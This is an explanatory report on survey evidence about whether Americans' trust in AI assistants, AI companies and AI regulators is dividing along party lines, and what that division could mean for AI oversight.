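# Political sorting of trust in AI assistants and its consequences for oversight

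## What it means to trust an AI assistant, and what political sorting is

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most widely used in the United States; others include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Polls and news reports usually call them chatbots. Each assistant uses a large language model, or model for short, to write its answers. The model has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Its answers can be wrong or lean towards one side of a political dispute, and readers often can't tell quickly. If Republicans and Democrats, the supporters of the two main American parties, come to trust different assistants, or different judges of the assistants, testing and regulating the technology gets harder. Nearly all the research on whether this is happening comes from the United States.

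*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults now use an AI assistant, and about a quarter use one daily. The figures come from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 people by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. The share was about a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), but Pew has since reworded the question, so the size of the rise is approximate. *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Because so few adults use Grok or Claude, any widespread opinion of either has to rest on something other than experience.

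Fewer people use assistants for purposes close to politics. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that 8% of adults were using them for election information in October, shortly before the midterms. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, found that 15% got news from them at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier. Overall use shows no visible difference by party. Gottfried and colleagues report 49% for Republicans and 50% for Democrats, counting independents who lean towards a party, and this one-point gap is smaller than the margin of error on either figure, which is more than two points.

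### Three objects of trust

People can trust or distrust at least three things when they use an AI assistant: the answers, the company or named model behind them, and the people who test or regulate AI. Ruth, a hypothetical bookkeeper, asks an assistant about tax deductions several times a week. She has checked dozens of its replies against the official guidance and found them right, so she trusts the answers, at least on tax. She does not trust the company, because she has heard its chief executive praise politicians she votes against and she suspects that it keeps her clients' figures. She also thinks that whichever party holds the White House will dictate the findings of the government office that tests the company's models. If a pollster asks Ruth whether she trusts AI, nobody reading the poll can tell which of these opinions produced her reply.

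Someone else may think the answers are unreliable but fully trust the laboratory that measures their reliability. Because a person can trust one and not the other, evidence about a company's reputation is a poor guide to whether people believe what its assistant tells them, and neither kind of evidence is a good guide to whether they trust regulators.

Stated trust also differs from reliance. Stated trust is what a person says in reply to a survey question, while reliance is acting on an assistant's answer, for example by claiming a deduction, taking a pill or changing a vote. Use is a poor measure of either. Haner reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from assistants say they come across inaccurate information there at least sometimes, so many people use a source they only partly believe. People who don't use assistants don't necessarily distrust them, either. When Gottfried and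 colleagues asked non-users why, six in ten named lack of interest as a major reason, more than named worries about privacy or accuracy. So although the two parties' voters use assistants at nearly the same rate, they may not trust them equally.

### Sorting, polarisation and dislike

Political sorting usually means the process by which people's views and their party come to match. *The Partisan Sort* (Levendusky, 2009) traces this change in the United States from the 1970s, when both big parties had strong liberal and conservative factions, to a time when liberals overwhelmingly side with the Democrats and conservatives with the Republicans. A single attitude can also sort. Trust in AI has sorted if party now predicts it and previously did not. A convenient measure is the partisan gap, which is the share of Republicans giving an answer minus the share of Democrats, in percentage points.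 If 40% of Republicans and 55% of Democrats trust an assistant, the gap is −15.

Polarisation differs from sorting in that views themselves move apart, leaving fewer people in the middle. The political scientist Morris Fiorina illustrates the difference in *The Political Parties Have Sorted* with an imaginary electorate of 300 people. The table shows that electorate's starting point and three possible outcomes. The last column is the Republican share of liberals minus the Democratic share.

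| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Partisan gap in share liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives | −40 |
| Polarisation alone | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives | −40 |
| Sorting alone | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives | −100 |
| Both | 150 liberals | none | 150 conservatives | −100 |

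In the second row, there are no moderates left, but the partisan gap is unchanged. In the third row, the gap is as wide as it can be, though nobody's views have become more extreme. Likewise, the public could split into people who strongly trust AI assistants and people who refuse to use them, and the partisan gap would stay at zero if the split were the same in both parties.

Sorting can happen when people change their views to fit their party, when they change party to fit their views, or when better-sorted younger voters replace older ones who die. Few people are likely to change party over AI assistants, so most sorting on AI would have to come from people changing their views. Fiorina adds that politicians and activists generally sort first and the attentive part of the public follows, sometimes slowly. On abortion, delegates to the parties' conventions had begun to diverge before the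 Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* ruling of 1973, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans took nearly two decades to do the same. ChatGPT only became public in 2022, so a small partisan gap in trust today would be weak evidence that sorting will not happen.

Affective polarisation, finally, is dislike and distrust of people in the other party, however far apart the two sides are on policy. Researchers often ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), then subtract the rating of the other party from the rating of the person's own. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average difference rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016, mainly because people rated the other party lower. This dislike also affects decisions that have nothing to do with government.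 In one experiment the paper describes, participants chose between two high-school students for a scholarship, and about 80% of each party picked the student who shared their party. If people came to see an AI company as the other party's company, they could dislike its assistant for that reason, even if they had no disagreement about AI policy.

To show that trust in AI has sorted politically, a researcher has to ask the same question, in the same words, at two or more dates and find a widening gap between Republicans and Democrats. The gap also has to remain when the researcher compares Republicans and Democrats of similar education, age, sex and job. Pew's survey found a gap that persists in this way, though between ethnic groups rather than parties. In that survey, 70% of Asian adults use AI assistants, compared with 46% to 49% of White, Hispanic and Black adults, and Gottfried and colleagues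 note that the pattern persists after they account for gender, age, income and education.

### How a partisan gap can arise

Party cues can cause trust in AI assistants to sort along political lines. A party cue is a signal, often from a politician, of which side a thing belongs to. Most voters have no time to study every issue, so they can use the position of a party they generally agree with as a shortcut. Chong and Mullinix (2019) found that parties sway voters most when a policy is unfamiliar or hard to place as left or right, and much less when voters know or can infer its consequences. AI assistants are new and do not obviously belong to either side, so party cues should easily move opinion about them. More information may weaken this influence. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) found in two large experiments that giving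 people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, while getting them to think harder did not.

A gap can also open because people discount a source they think is hostile. Source credibility is the degree to which a listener believes that a source knows the truth and means to tell it. A voter who thinks a company has tuned its model against her party has a reason to trust its answers on immigration less, and perhaps its answers on unrelated topics such as arthritis. To an observer, this looks much like motivated reasoning, in which a person rejects information because the conclusion is unwelcome. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* argues that the evidence usually cited for motivated reasoning about the climate fits equally well with people who want accurate beliefs but disagree about which evidence is credible. The distinction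 matters for AI because a good independent test of the model might win back someone who doubts the source but would do little for someone who dislikes the answer.

Composition effects are gaps between the parties that come from differences in education, job, age or sex rather than from party itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates trust an assistant's answers, whichever party they support, and that graduates make up 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans. Then 54% of Democrats trust the answers (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30), and 46% of Republicans do (0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30). The gap of −8 points (Republicans minus Democrats) comes entirely from education and disappears when graduates are compared only with other graduates.

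The danger is real for AI because its use varies so much by age and income. Gottfried and colleagues report that 66% of adults under 30 use assistants, compared with 23% of those aged 65 or over, and that 66% of people on upper incomes use them, compared with 41% of those on lower incomes. Controls can also reveal a gap that the raw figures hide, for instance if the party with older voters likes the assistants better than its voters' ages would predict.

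According to *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research*, when party leaders openly disagree, college-educated Republicans and Democrats tend to differ more than less educated ones, because they are better at recognising party cues. A partisan gap in trust that is widest among graduates would therefore point towards party cues. If the gap arose only because the parties differ in how educated their supporters are, Republican and Democratic graduates would trust AI assistants equally.

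### Why a poll needs an experiment

Pollsters can measure a partisan gap in trust and use controls to rule out some explanations for it. They cannot rule out all of them, because people who differ in party also differ in many ways that pollsters did not ask about. The direction of causation can also be unclear. Iyengar and colleagues describe this problem in research on partisan news. People exposed to it tend to be more hostile to the other party, but the most hostile people are also the keenest to watch. Similarly, trust might lead people to use an AI assistant, or using one might lead them to trust it.

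A randomised experiment avoids this problem by letting chance decide who sees what. If researchers tell half the participants that an assistant's maker supports the Democrats and tell the other half nothing, any difference in trust beyond what chance would produce comes from the message. Researchers can't randomly assign people to a party, so they randomise the message and compare how Republicans and Democrats respond to it.

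Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, found that party endorsements influenced people without motivated reasoning, which did appear when people had to argue a side. The first experiment used real American ballot propositions that had backers and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could vary which party participants saw endorsing each one. An endorsement from a participant's own party moved voting intentions more than twice as much as a reason in the proposition's favour. If party loyalty changed how people read arguments, an endorsement should have had more effect when it came before the arguments than after, but it did not. In a second experiment, without party labels, participants had to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about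 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%.

Such experiments show that a cue can create a gap. Whether cues created the gap in a particular poll also depends on how many people encountered those cues in ordinary life and whether anyone was contradicting the cues at the time.

### What oversight needs from the public

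Oversight is the testing, standards, laws and enforcement that people outside a company use to check its AI. Much of it relies on model evaluations, which are repeatable tests of what a model does, such as how often it answers accurately. Some measure political slant, which is how much an answer favours one side of a dispute.

Some parts of oversight work without public trust. A court can fine a company whose customers have never heard of the regulator, and engineers can fix a fault whatever voters think of the person who found it. But a published warning that an assistant gives bad medical advice protects only the readers who believe the tester. Oversight also needs laws and budgets, which depend on votes, and a testing agency that one party's supporters see as a tool of the other party may lose staff or independence when the government changes. Low trust can do damage even without a partisan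 gap, because Republicans and Democrats who distrust a regulator equally will both ignore its warnings. Tests of political slant probably face the most trouble, because the tester has to decide what an even-handed answer looks like, and anyone who already suspects the tester's politics can dispute that decision as well as the result.

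## Polls on whether AI gives accurate information

Republicans and Democrats in the United States are about equally likely to say they trust AI to give accurate information. YouGov (2026), a polling company, asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April how much they trusted artificial intelligence to "provide accurate information". The share answering "a great deal" or "a fair amount" was 47% among Democrats, 50% among Republicans and 46% among independents. YouGov also asked about trust in AI to "make unbiased decisions", which is closer to the worry that a model favours one side. Fewer people trusted AI to do this, but the parties were again close, at 35% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans.

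### How much a three-point gap means

The partisan gap on accuracy is +3 points (Republicans minus Democrats). A poll with a few hundred people from each party can easily produce a gap of that size by luck. The standard error measures this luck. It is, roughly, how far the gap in one random sample typically falls from the gap in the whole population. For each party, multiply the share who trust AI by the share who don't, and divide by the number of people who answered. Then add the two results and take the square root. YouGov had answers from 360 Democrats and 305 Republicans, so the standard error is

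√(0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 360 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 305) ≈ 0.039, or 3.9 points.

Pollsters usually allow about two standard errors on either side of a result, a range that captures the true figure in 95% of random samples. The range for this gap is −5 to +11, so the gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Even that range is too narrow, because YouGov counts some respondents more heavily than others to make its sample resemble the country. The heaviest answer counts nearly a hundred times as much as the lightest. Uneven weights make estimates less precise, as a smaller sample would. YouGov's weights have a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.809, so the usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 0.809²), or 1.29. (The same correction turns a simple margin of ±3.0 points for the full sample into the ±3.8 that YouGov publishes.) The standard error of the gap rises to 5.0 points,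 and the true gap could be anything from a 7-point Democratic lead to a 13-point Republican one. The survey's widest gap on trust is also slightly smaller than its margin of error of 9.6 points, with 45% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusting AI to create original ideas.

The poll is good evidence against a very large partisan gap but weak evidence against a modest one. To reduce the margin of error on the gap to three points, a pollster using similar weights would need about 3,500 Democrats and 3,500 Republicans. The margin of error calculation also assumes a random sample, whereas YouGov draws its respondents from a panel of volunteers.

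### Other polls, other wordings

Several other polls from the same period also found a small gap, which makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults, reached by random telephone dialling in March, how much of the time they could trust "the information generated by AI". Two more surveys asked specifically about politics. In June, the firm Noble Predictive Insights asked 2,585 voters, including 915 Republicans and 1,013 Democrats, whether they trusted AI to provide accurate and unbiased information about politics and current events. The Center Square, the news service that commissioned the poll, published the results as *Poll: Most Americans don't trust AI for news*. Shin (2026), in *Where Americans get and trust political information*, analysed an October 2025 survey by Washington University in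 St. Louis that asked 2,954 people how often they trusted political information from AI assistants, social media and traditional media.

Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) measures comfort with AI assistants more than belief in their accuracy. In March the polling firm asked 1,000 adults how comfortable they would be using an AI assistant to help them decide which candidate to vote for in the midterms. Someone could think an assistant perfectly accurate and still not want its help with a vote.

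| Poll and subject | Answers counted as trust | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov: accurate information | A great deal or a fair amount | 47% | 46% | 50% | +3 |
| YouGov: unbiased decisions | A great deal or a fair amount | 35% | 28% | 37% | +2 |
| Quinnipiac University: information generated by AI | Almost all or most of the time | 20% | 21% | 19% | −1 |
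| The Center Square: political information | "A great deal" (probably the top two answers) | 34% | 28% | 39% | +5 |
| Shin: political information | Just about always or most of the time | About 10% | About 10% | About 10% | About 0 |
| Verasight: choosing a candidate | Very or somewhat comfortable | 37% | 33% | 41% | +4 |

Overall levels of trust vary a lot, mainly because the questions differ. People are much more willing to say they have "a fair amount" of trust than that they trust AI "most of the time", so the 47% in one row isn't comparable with the 20% in another. The gaps between political groups are safer to compare, and all of them are small.

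The five-point gap in The Center Square's poll comes closest to a real difference. Its report describes the figures as the share trusting AI "a great deal", but they probably combine the top two answers. Since 57% of all voters chose the two lowest answers, more than a third choosing "a great deal" would leave almost nobody for the answer in between. Before accounting for weights, the margin of error on the gap is 4.3 points, slightly less than the gap itself. Weights as uneven as YouGov's would increase the margin to 5.5 points, more than the gap. Any true gap in trust is therefore probably a few points, with Republicans slightly more trusting.

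Independents trust AI less than Republicans or Democrats do when a question touches on bias or politics. They are level with partisans on plain accuracy but seven to nine points behind on YouGov's question about unbiased decisions, and they also come last in The Center Square's and Verasight's polls. People who distrust both parties may distrust anything that offers to guide them through politics. That would be a political pattern in trust, but it wouldn't show up in the partisan gap, which only compares Republicans with Democrats.

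Shin's survey is the best evidence that these questions can detect partisan differences, because the same people rated other sources on the same scale. More than half of the Democrats trusted political information from traditional media at least most of the time, against roughly one in four Republicans. That gap was about 25 points, while there was almost none for AI assistants. However, more than half of all respondents said they "almost never" trusted AI assistants on politics, and such low trust in both parties leaves little room for a gap.

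The parties do differ in how they feel about AI in general. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about it, though the same people barely differed by party on whether to trust its information. When YouGov asked people to pick words for their feelings about advances in AI, 45% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans picked "skeptical". A Democrat may fear what AI will do to jobs, for instance, and still believe its answers about tax deductions. Readers therefore can't infer much about trust in AI's answers from a headline about partisan attitudes to AI unless it also gives the poll question.

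None of this shows whether trust is starting to sort by party, because sorting is a change over time. In polling by Quinnipiac University (2026), 22% of adults trusted AI's information at least most of the time in April 2025, and 21% did in March 2026. The flat total could hide Republicans and Democrats moving in opposite directions, but because they ended one point apart, such movement would have narrowed the gap between them. No comparable survey from another country that splits trust in AI's answers by party or left-right position has been found, though one may well exist.

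### Naming the operator

The questions in the table are about AI in general and don't name a company or a model. Large partisan gaps in trust of particular companies could therefore cancel out. Suppose 60% of Republicans trusted Grok and 40% trusted Claude, while the figures for Democrats were reversed. If half of each party thought of Grok when a pollster said "AI" and the other half thought of Claude, the poll would show 50% trust in both parties.

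YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026), a question from 5 October, does name an operator, the federal government, whose AI assistant would answer people's questions about government services. Answers to such a question depend on attitudes towards both the technology and its operator, and Republicans and Democrats differ a great deal in how much they trust the federal government.

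In another survey, YouGov found that 67% of Republicans but only 22% of Democrats trusted the federal government's data about the economy. These attitudes can change quickly. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked about information from federal agencies in general. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the share with at least moderate trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats, so Republicans went from 46 points below Democrats to 8 points above them.

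If people treat a federal assistant as they treat federal statistics, Republicans would trust it more under a Republican president and Democrats would trust it more under a Democratic one, even if the model never changed. This is an inference from attitudes to government data, and people may well see a tool for renewing a passport as less political than a jobs report. A pollster could test the inference by telling only a random half of the sample that the government runs the assistant. Comparing YouGov's October question with its spring survey would not test this, because the two differ in subject as well as in operator.

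### Use at work

Democrats and Republicans also seem to differ in how often they use AI at work. In *The Politics of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bloom and Makridis (2026) report that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI at work daily or a few times a week in the first quarter of 2026. The data come from a Gallup panel that asks American workers how often they use AI in their role.

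Bloom and Makridis then asked whether party explains the difference. The version of their paper that covers mid-2024 to the end of 2025 uses 34,749 responses from 17,369 workers aged 25 to 65. It counts independents with the party they had most recently named and leaves out those who had never named one. Over that period, Democrats were 4.8 points more likely than Republicans to use AI frequently. Among people with the same level of education, the difference fell to 0.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

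Differences in education account for nearly all of the 4.8-point gap in frequent AI use between Democrats and Republicans. In this sample, 57% of Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of Republicans, and graduates were 16.2 points more likely to be frequent users than people who never went to college. The 27-point difference in degrees therefore accounts for about 4.4 points of the gap (0.27 × 16.2). A larger share of Republicans had some college without a degree, and that group uses AI a little more than people with no college, which offsets about 0.4 points. That leaves 0.8 points (4.8 − 4.4 + 0.4) that education doesn't explain.

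Bloom and Makridis also compared Democrats and Republicans of similar age, sex, race and family situation who worked in the same broad occupation and industry. In this comparison, Democrats were 2.1 points *less* likely to use AI frequently.

The Democratic lead in AI use grew from 3.6 points in the second quarter of 2024 to 5.3 points at the end of 2025, on the same question each time. But use was rising quickly in both parties, and fastest in the sort of jobs that graduates hold, so education alone would widen the gap, without political sorting. Beliefs about job loss may be sorting by party. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to expect technology to eliminate their jobs until the end of 2025, but the revised paper by Bloom and Makridis reports a gap of 4.2 points by the first quarter of 2026, and their controls do not account for it.

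The same arithmetic works in the opposite direction for trust. In YouGov's survey, 57% of graduates and 42% of non-graduates trusted AI to provide accurate information. This 15-point gap is far outside the margin of error and much bigger than the one between the parties. If the share of graduates in that survey was 27 points higher among Democrats, as in the Gallup panel, education alone should have put them about 4 points ahead on trust, yet they were 3 points behind. Sex explains part of this, since men trusted AI more than women did (53% against 42%) and more of the Republicans in Gallup's panel were men. Allowing for both, Republicans would be perhaps 5 or 6 points more trusting than similar Democrats. This is a rough estimate, because it applies the make-up of the workforce to all adults, and even 6 points would fall within the poll's margin of error. But education can't explain the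 small Republican lead.

### Use without much trust

People who use AI more trust it more. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found in a November 2025 survey of 1,090 adults that 80% of those who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in its information, compared with 20% of those who never used it. NORC interprets this as a sign that familiarity builds confidence. But in Quinnipiac University's polls, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in a year while trust in its information stayed the same, which fits that explanation poorly. Perhaps people who already trusted AI took it up first, and the newer users are warier.

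A partisan difference in reliance on AI would matter most in elections, but the few figures on election use by party are also close. In Shin's survey, 22% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats had got political information from an AI assistant in the previous week. Only a third of this group said they had used an assistant to find information about politics, so many hadn't been looking for it. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports on a May survey of 1,892 registered voters by the pollster Change Research. Among people planning to vote Republican, 17% said they were likely to use an AI assistant to learn about candidates, compared with 15% of those planning to vote Democratic and 9% of the undecided. The parties differed a little more in the share who said they were very unlikely to do so, which was 60% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

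In October, Van Green found that 8% of adults used assistants for election information, and most of them wanted facts. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the same survey, 76% of this group had asked about candidates' positions and 71% had checked claims they had come across elsewhere. Four in ten, or about 3% of all adults, had asked for suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. Many more were comfortable with the idea: in Verasight's March survey, 37% said they would be comfortable using an assistant to help them decide. With 427 respondents, the group in the October survey is too small to show much about party differences. If it split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, a difference in what the two sides ask for would have to exceed about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance.

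Age divides this group more clearly. In the same report, 11% of adults under 50 use AI assistants for election information, compared with 4% of those aged 50 and over. These figures also leave out people who read AI answers without seeking them out. In Change Research's survey, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google often places an AI-written summary above its results.

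## The Axios Harris poll and the parties' changing views of AI companies

Republicans and Democrats barely differ on whether AI gives accurate information, but their views of the companies that make it have diverged. The Axios Harris Poll 100, which the news outlet Axios publishes with the polling firm Harris, ranks companies each year by their reputation among Americans. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's 2026 scores from the two parties were only 1 point apart.

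### How the poll scores a company

Axios (2026) describes how Harris builds the ranking. In December 2025, Harris asked 6,226 people to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst. The 100 companies with the most mentions, good or bad, made the list. In February and March 2026, a second sample of 18,523 people picked out the companies they knew and rated a few of them on qualities such as trust, character and business trajectory. (Axios says each person rated three companies, but the Harris Poll says two, which fits the sample size better.) Harris combined the ratings from about 325 people per company into a score out of 100.

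The partisan gap is the average Republican score minus the average Democratic score. For example, Axios (2025) reported that the grocery chain Trader Joe's scored 81.1 among Republicans and 82.9 among Democrats, a gap of −1.8. The gap is measured in points on a rating scale, so OpenAI's 12-point gap doesn't mean that the share of Republicans who trust it is 12 percentage points higher than the share of Democrats who do.

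This also doesn't mean that Democrats strongly dislike OpenAI. Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024) put the company's overall score at 71.8. If the score was still about 72 in 2026, and the parties counted equally, Republicans would have given OpenAI about 78 and Democrats about 66. Even the lower figure would be above the general public's 2024 scores for Meta (59.6) and X (58.8).

People only rate companies they know, so the raters are not a cross-section of the public. A Caltech survey found that men were 8.5 points more likely than women to have heard of OpenAI and about 12 points more likely to have heard of Anthropic. Awareness of some AI companies also differed by party. People who know these companies may also be unusually likely to know which politicians the companies have good relations with.

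### Whether the change is real

Each company had 325 raters, perhaps 100 to 150 from each party, so chance could move the gap between the parties by several points. The rest of the ranking gives a rough estimate of this error. Axios (2026) reports an average gap of 2.3 points among the ten top-rated companies, regardless of which party rated each one higher. Random error alone produces an average gap of about 0.8 standard errors. So even if the parties had no real disagreement about those ten companies, the standard error would be only about 2.9 points (2.3 ÷ 0.8).

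The standard error of a change between two polls is √2 times that of a single poll, or 4.1 points, so two standard errors are 8.2 points. OpenAI's 11-point rise is therefore probably too big to be chance, although people may disagree more about OpenAI than about Chewy, the pet-supplies retailer that ranked first, which would make OpenAI's score noisier.

Axios also picked OpenAI from a list of 100 companies, and the most striking change on a long list is usually partly due to chance. But Axios reports that the gaps between the parties also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok, though it doesn't say by how much, and so many technology companies are unlikely to have moved in the same direction by chance. The article gives no party figures for Microsoft, whose overall score in 2024 was 77.5.

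A change in the poll's method is harder to rule out as an explanation. In 2024, raters judged companies on nine dimensions (Axios, 2024). For 2026, Harris dropped growth, innovation, values and good causes, and added relevance. Harris found that this changed companies' overall scores by only 0.1 points on average, but an overall score can stay the same while the partisan gap changes. For instance, if Democrats had admired OpenAI mainly for its innovation, dropping that dimension would have widened the gap without anyone changing their mind.

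Pew Research Center avoided this problem by repeating a question. Its *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the share of adults with little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2024, this was 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats. By February 2026, it was 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats, so Republicans had gone from 1 point more distrustful than Democrats to 12 points less. The total was 59% in both years because the parties moved in opposite directions by similar amounts. OpenAI also ranked 68th in the Axios Harris poll in both 2024 and 2026.

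Pew's result is the clearest sign so far that trust in AI companies is sorting by party, though the figures do not control for education, age or job. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll for the progressive advocacy group Demand Progress, found an even wider gap on a narrower question. In that poll, 78% of Democrats, 75% of independents and 58% of Republicans distrusted AI developers to give safety enough priority.

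Anthropic came 15th in the 2026 ranking. John Gerzema, Harris's chief executive, told Axios that "with the exception of Anthropic, they've all shifted to the right". But The Washington Times (2026) notes that Anthropic was in the poll for the first time, so it had no earlier score for comparison. The rating period ended on 3 March, so the results may reflect little of the public's reaction to the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

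Axios adds that AI companies with narrow partisan gaps generally had better reputations. Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies use, is an exception because it ranked fourth overall in The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) even though its partisan gap widened.

### How the parties feel about AI itself

In June 2025, the parties appeared to agree about AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reported that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use. Two years earlier, the figures had been 59% and 46%. The partisan gap had therefore shifted by 14 points, from concern being 13 points higher among Republicans to 1 point higher among Democrats. The agreement may have been only a temporary stage in a shift toward a new disagreement.

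Polls from 2026 fit that interpretation. NBC News (2026) surveyed 1,000 registered voters between 27 February and 3 March and found Republicans evenly split, with 33% positive about AI and 33% negative. Among Democrats, 20% were positive and 56% negative. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found that Democrats were much more likely to call AI's risks very serious. The table shows the share giving the negative answer in each poll, and a minus sign means that share was higher among Democrats.

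| Poll and answer | Date | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop: more concerned than excited | 2023 | 46% | Counted with the party they lean towards | 59% | +13 |
| Anderson and Bishop: more concerned than excited | June 2025 | 51% | Counted with the party they lean towards | 50% | −1 |
| NBC News: negative view of AI | February–March 2026 | 56% | 48% | 33% | −23 |
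| YouGov: AI risks are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 45% | 29% | −24 |

The drop from −1 to −23 overstates how fast opinion moved, because Pew and NBC asked different questions. Pew offers "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, and 37% of adults chose it in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). A Republican who is a little more worried than excited counts as concerned in Pew's figures but might tell NBC that they feel neutral about AI.

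Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. In early October, this progressive polling project found that 54% of Republicans viewed AI favourably and 39% unfavourably, a net rating of +15, up from −1 a month before. President Trump had met AI executives at a summit in between, but the 16-point rise could also be sampling error. If each survey included about 400 Republicans, the margin of error on the change would be about 14 points, or 18 with weights as uneven as those in YouGov's spring survey. The net rating had also been +17 in December 2025, so Republican opinion hardly changed over ten months.

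Navigator and NBC disagree most about Democrats. In an earlier survey, Navigator Research put AI's net rating at +17 among Republicans and +2 among Democrats, while NBC's figures work out at 0 and −36. The gap is partly because more of NBC's respondents gave a neutral answer or none (28%, compared with 9% in Navigator's October survey). That can't explain all of it, because even if every Democrat without a positive or negative view in NBC's poll had chosen "favourable", the result would have been 44% to 56%, or −12. The dates, samples and wording also differ, and any of these could account for the rest. Both pollsters found Republicans more favourable than Democrats, but their results differ too much to support a single figure for how much Democrats dislike AI.

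### What moved the parties

Axios suggests that Trump's embrace of AI may be reassuring Republicans. The timing fits a presidential effect better among Republicans than among Democrats. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% to 46% between 2021 and 2023, while Joe Biden was president, and by only five points more in the next two years. The Republican share fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, a period that includes Trump's return. But much else happened in those years, including warnings from AI executives that their products would replace workers. A change of party in the White House would be a better test. If the president's party drives these attitudes, they should then reverse, as trust in information from federal agencies did after Biden left office.

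The president's influence on opinion of AI in general can't explain why OpenAI's gap was at least 11 points wider than Anthropic's, because the same survey measured both companies under the same president. Something about the companies themselves, or about who knows them, must also matter. Their leaders' relations with the administration are an obvious candidate. Musk's companies show that a leader's politics can affect how people see a company. Axios (2025) reported that Tesla fell from 8th place in 2021 to 95th in 2025, apparently because of Musk's political activism, and that Republicans viewed Musk's largest companies more favourably than Democrats did.

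But most AI executives are less famous than Musk. Navigator found that 65% of Americans did not know of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and 83% did not know of Anthropic's, Dario Amodei. People who know a company well enough to rate it are probably more familiar with its leader, though the published results don't show whether that knowledge affected their ratings. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg is well known but unpopular even among Republicans, with a net rating of −12, compared with −26 among all Americans. So if Republicans rate Meta more highly than Democrats do, it is probably more because Democrats dislike Zuckerberg than because Republicans like him.

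Democrats and Republicans differ too little in fear for their own job prospects to explain much of the partisan gap in OpenAI's ratings. In the Axios Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. If people with this fear rated OpenAI 20 points lower than everyone else, the 8-point difference between the parties would produce a gap of only 1.6 points (0.08 × 20). Even if every fearful person gave OpenAI zero and everyone else gave it 100, the gap would be only 8 points. This calculation leaves out fears for other people's jobs, which may matter more. The Harris Poll reports that Democrats are much more likely than Republicans to believe that AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates, but does not give the figures.

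Axios also points to age, since young voters lean Democratic and worry about entry-level jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64* reports that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) reports that 51% of adults aged 30 to 49 are also more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 55% of those under 30.

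NBC found larger differences by age and sex, with a net rating of −44 among voters aged 18 to 34 and +2 among men over 50. Even these differences can't account for the 36-point gap between the parties' net ratings. If the electorate contained only those two groups, the share of young voters would have to be about 78 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans (36 ÷ 46). Comparing Republicans and Democrats with the same education would probably widen the gap, because Democrats are more likely to have degrees and, as Micah Roberts, one of NBC's pollsters, noted, negativity towards AI falls as education rises.

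The data make age and fear for one's own job unlikely as main causes. But they can't separate the effect of a new president from the effect of company leaders' friendship with him, because the two changes happened at about the same time.

### Distrust on the left and "woke AI"

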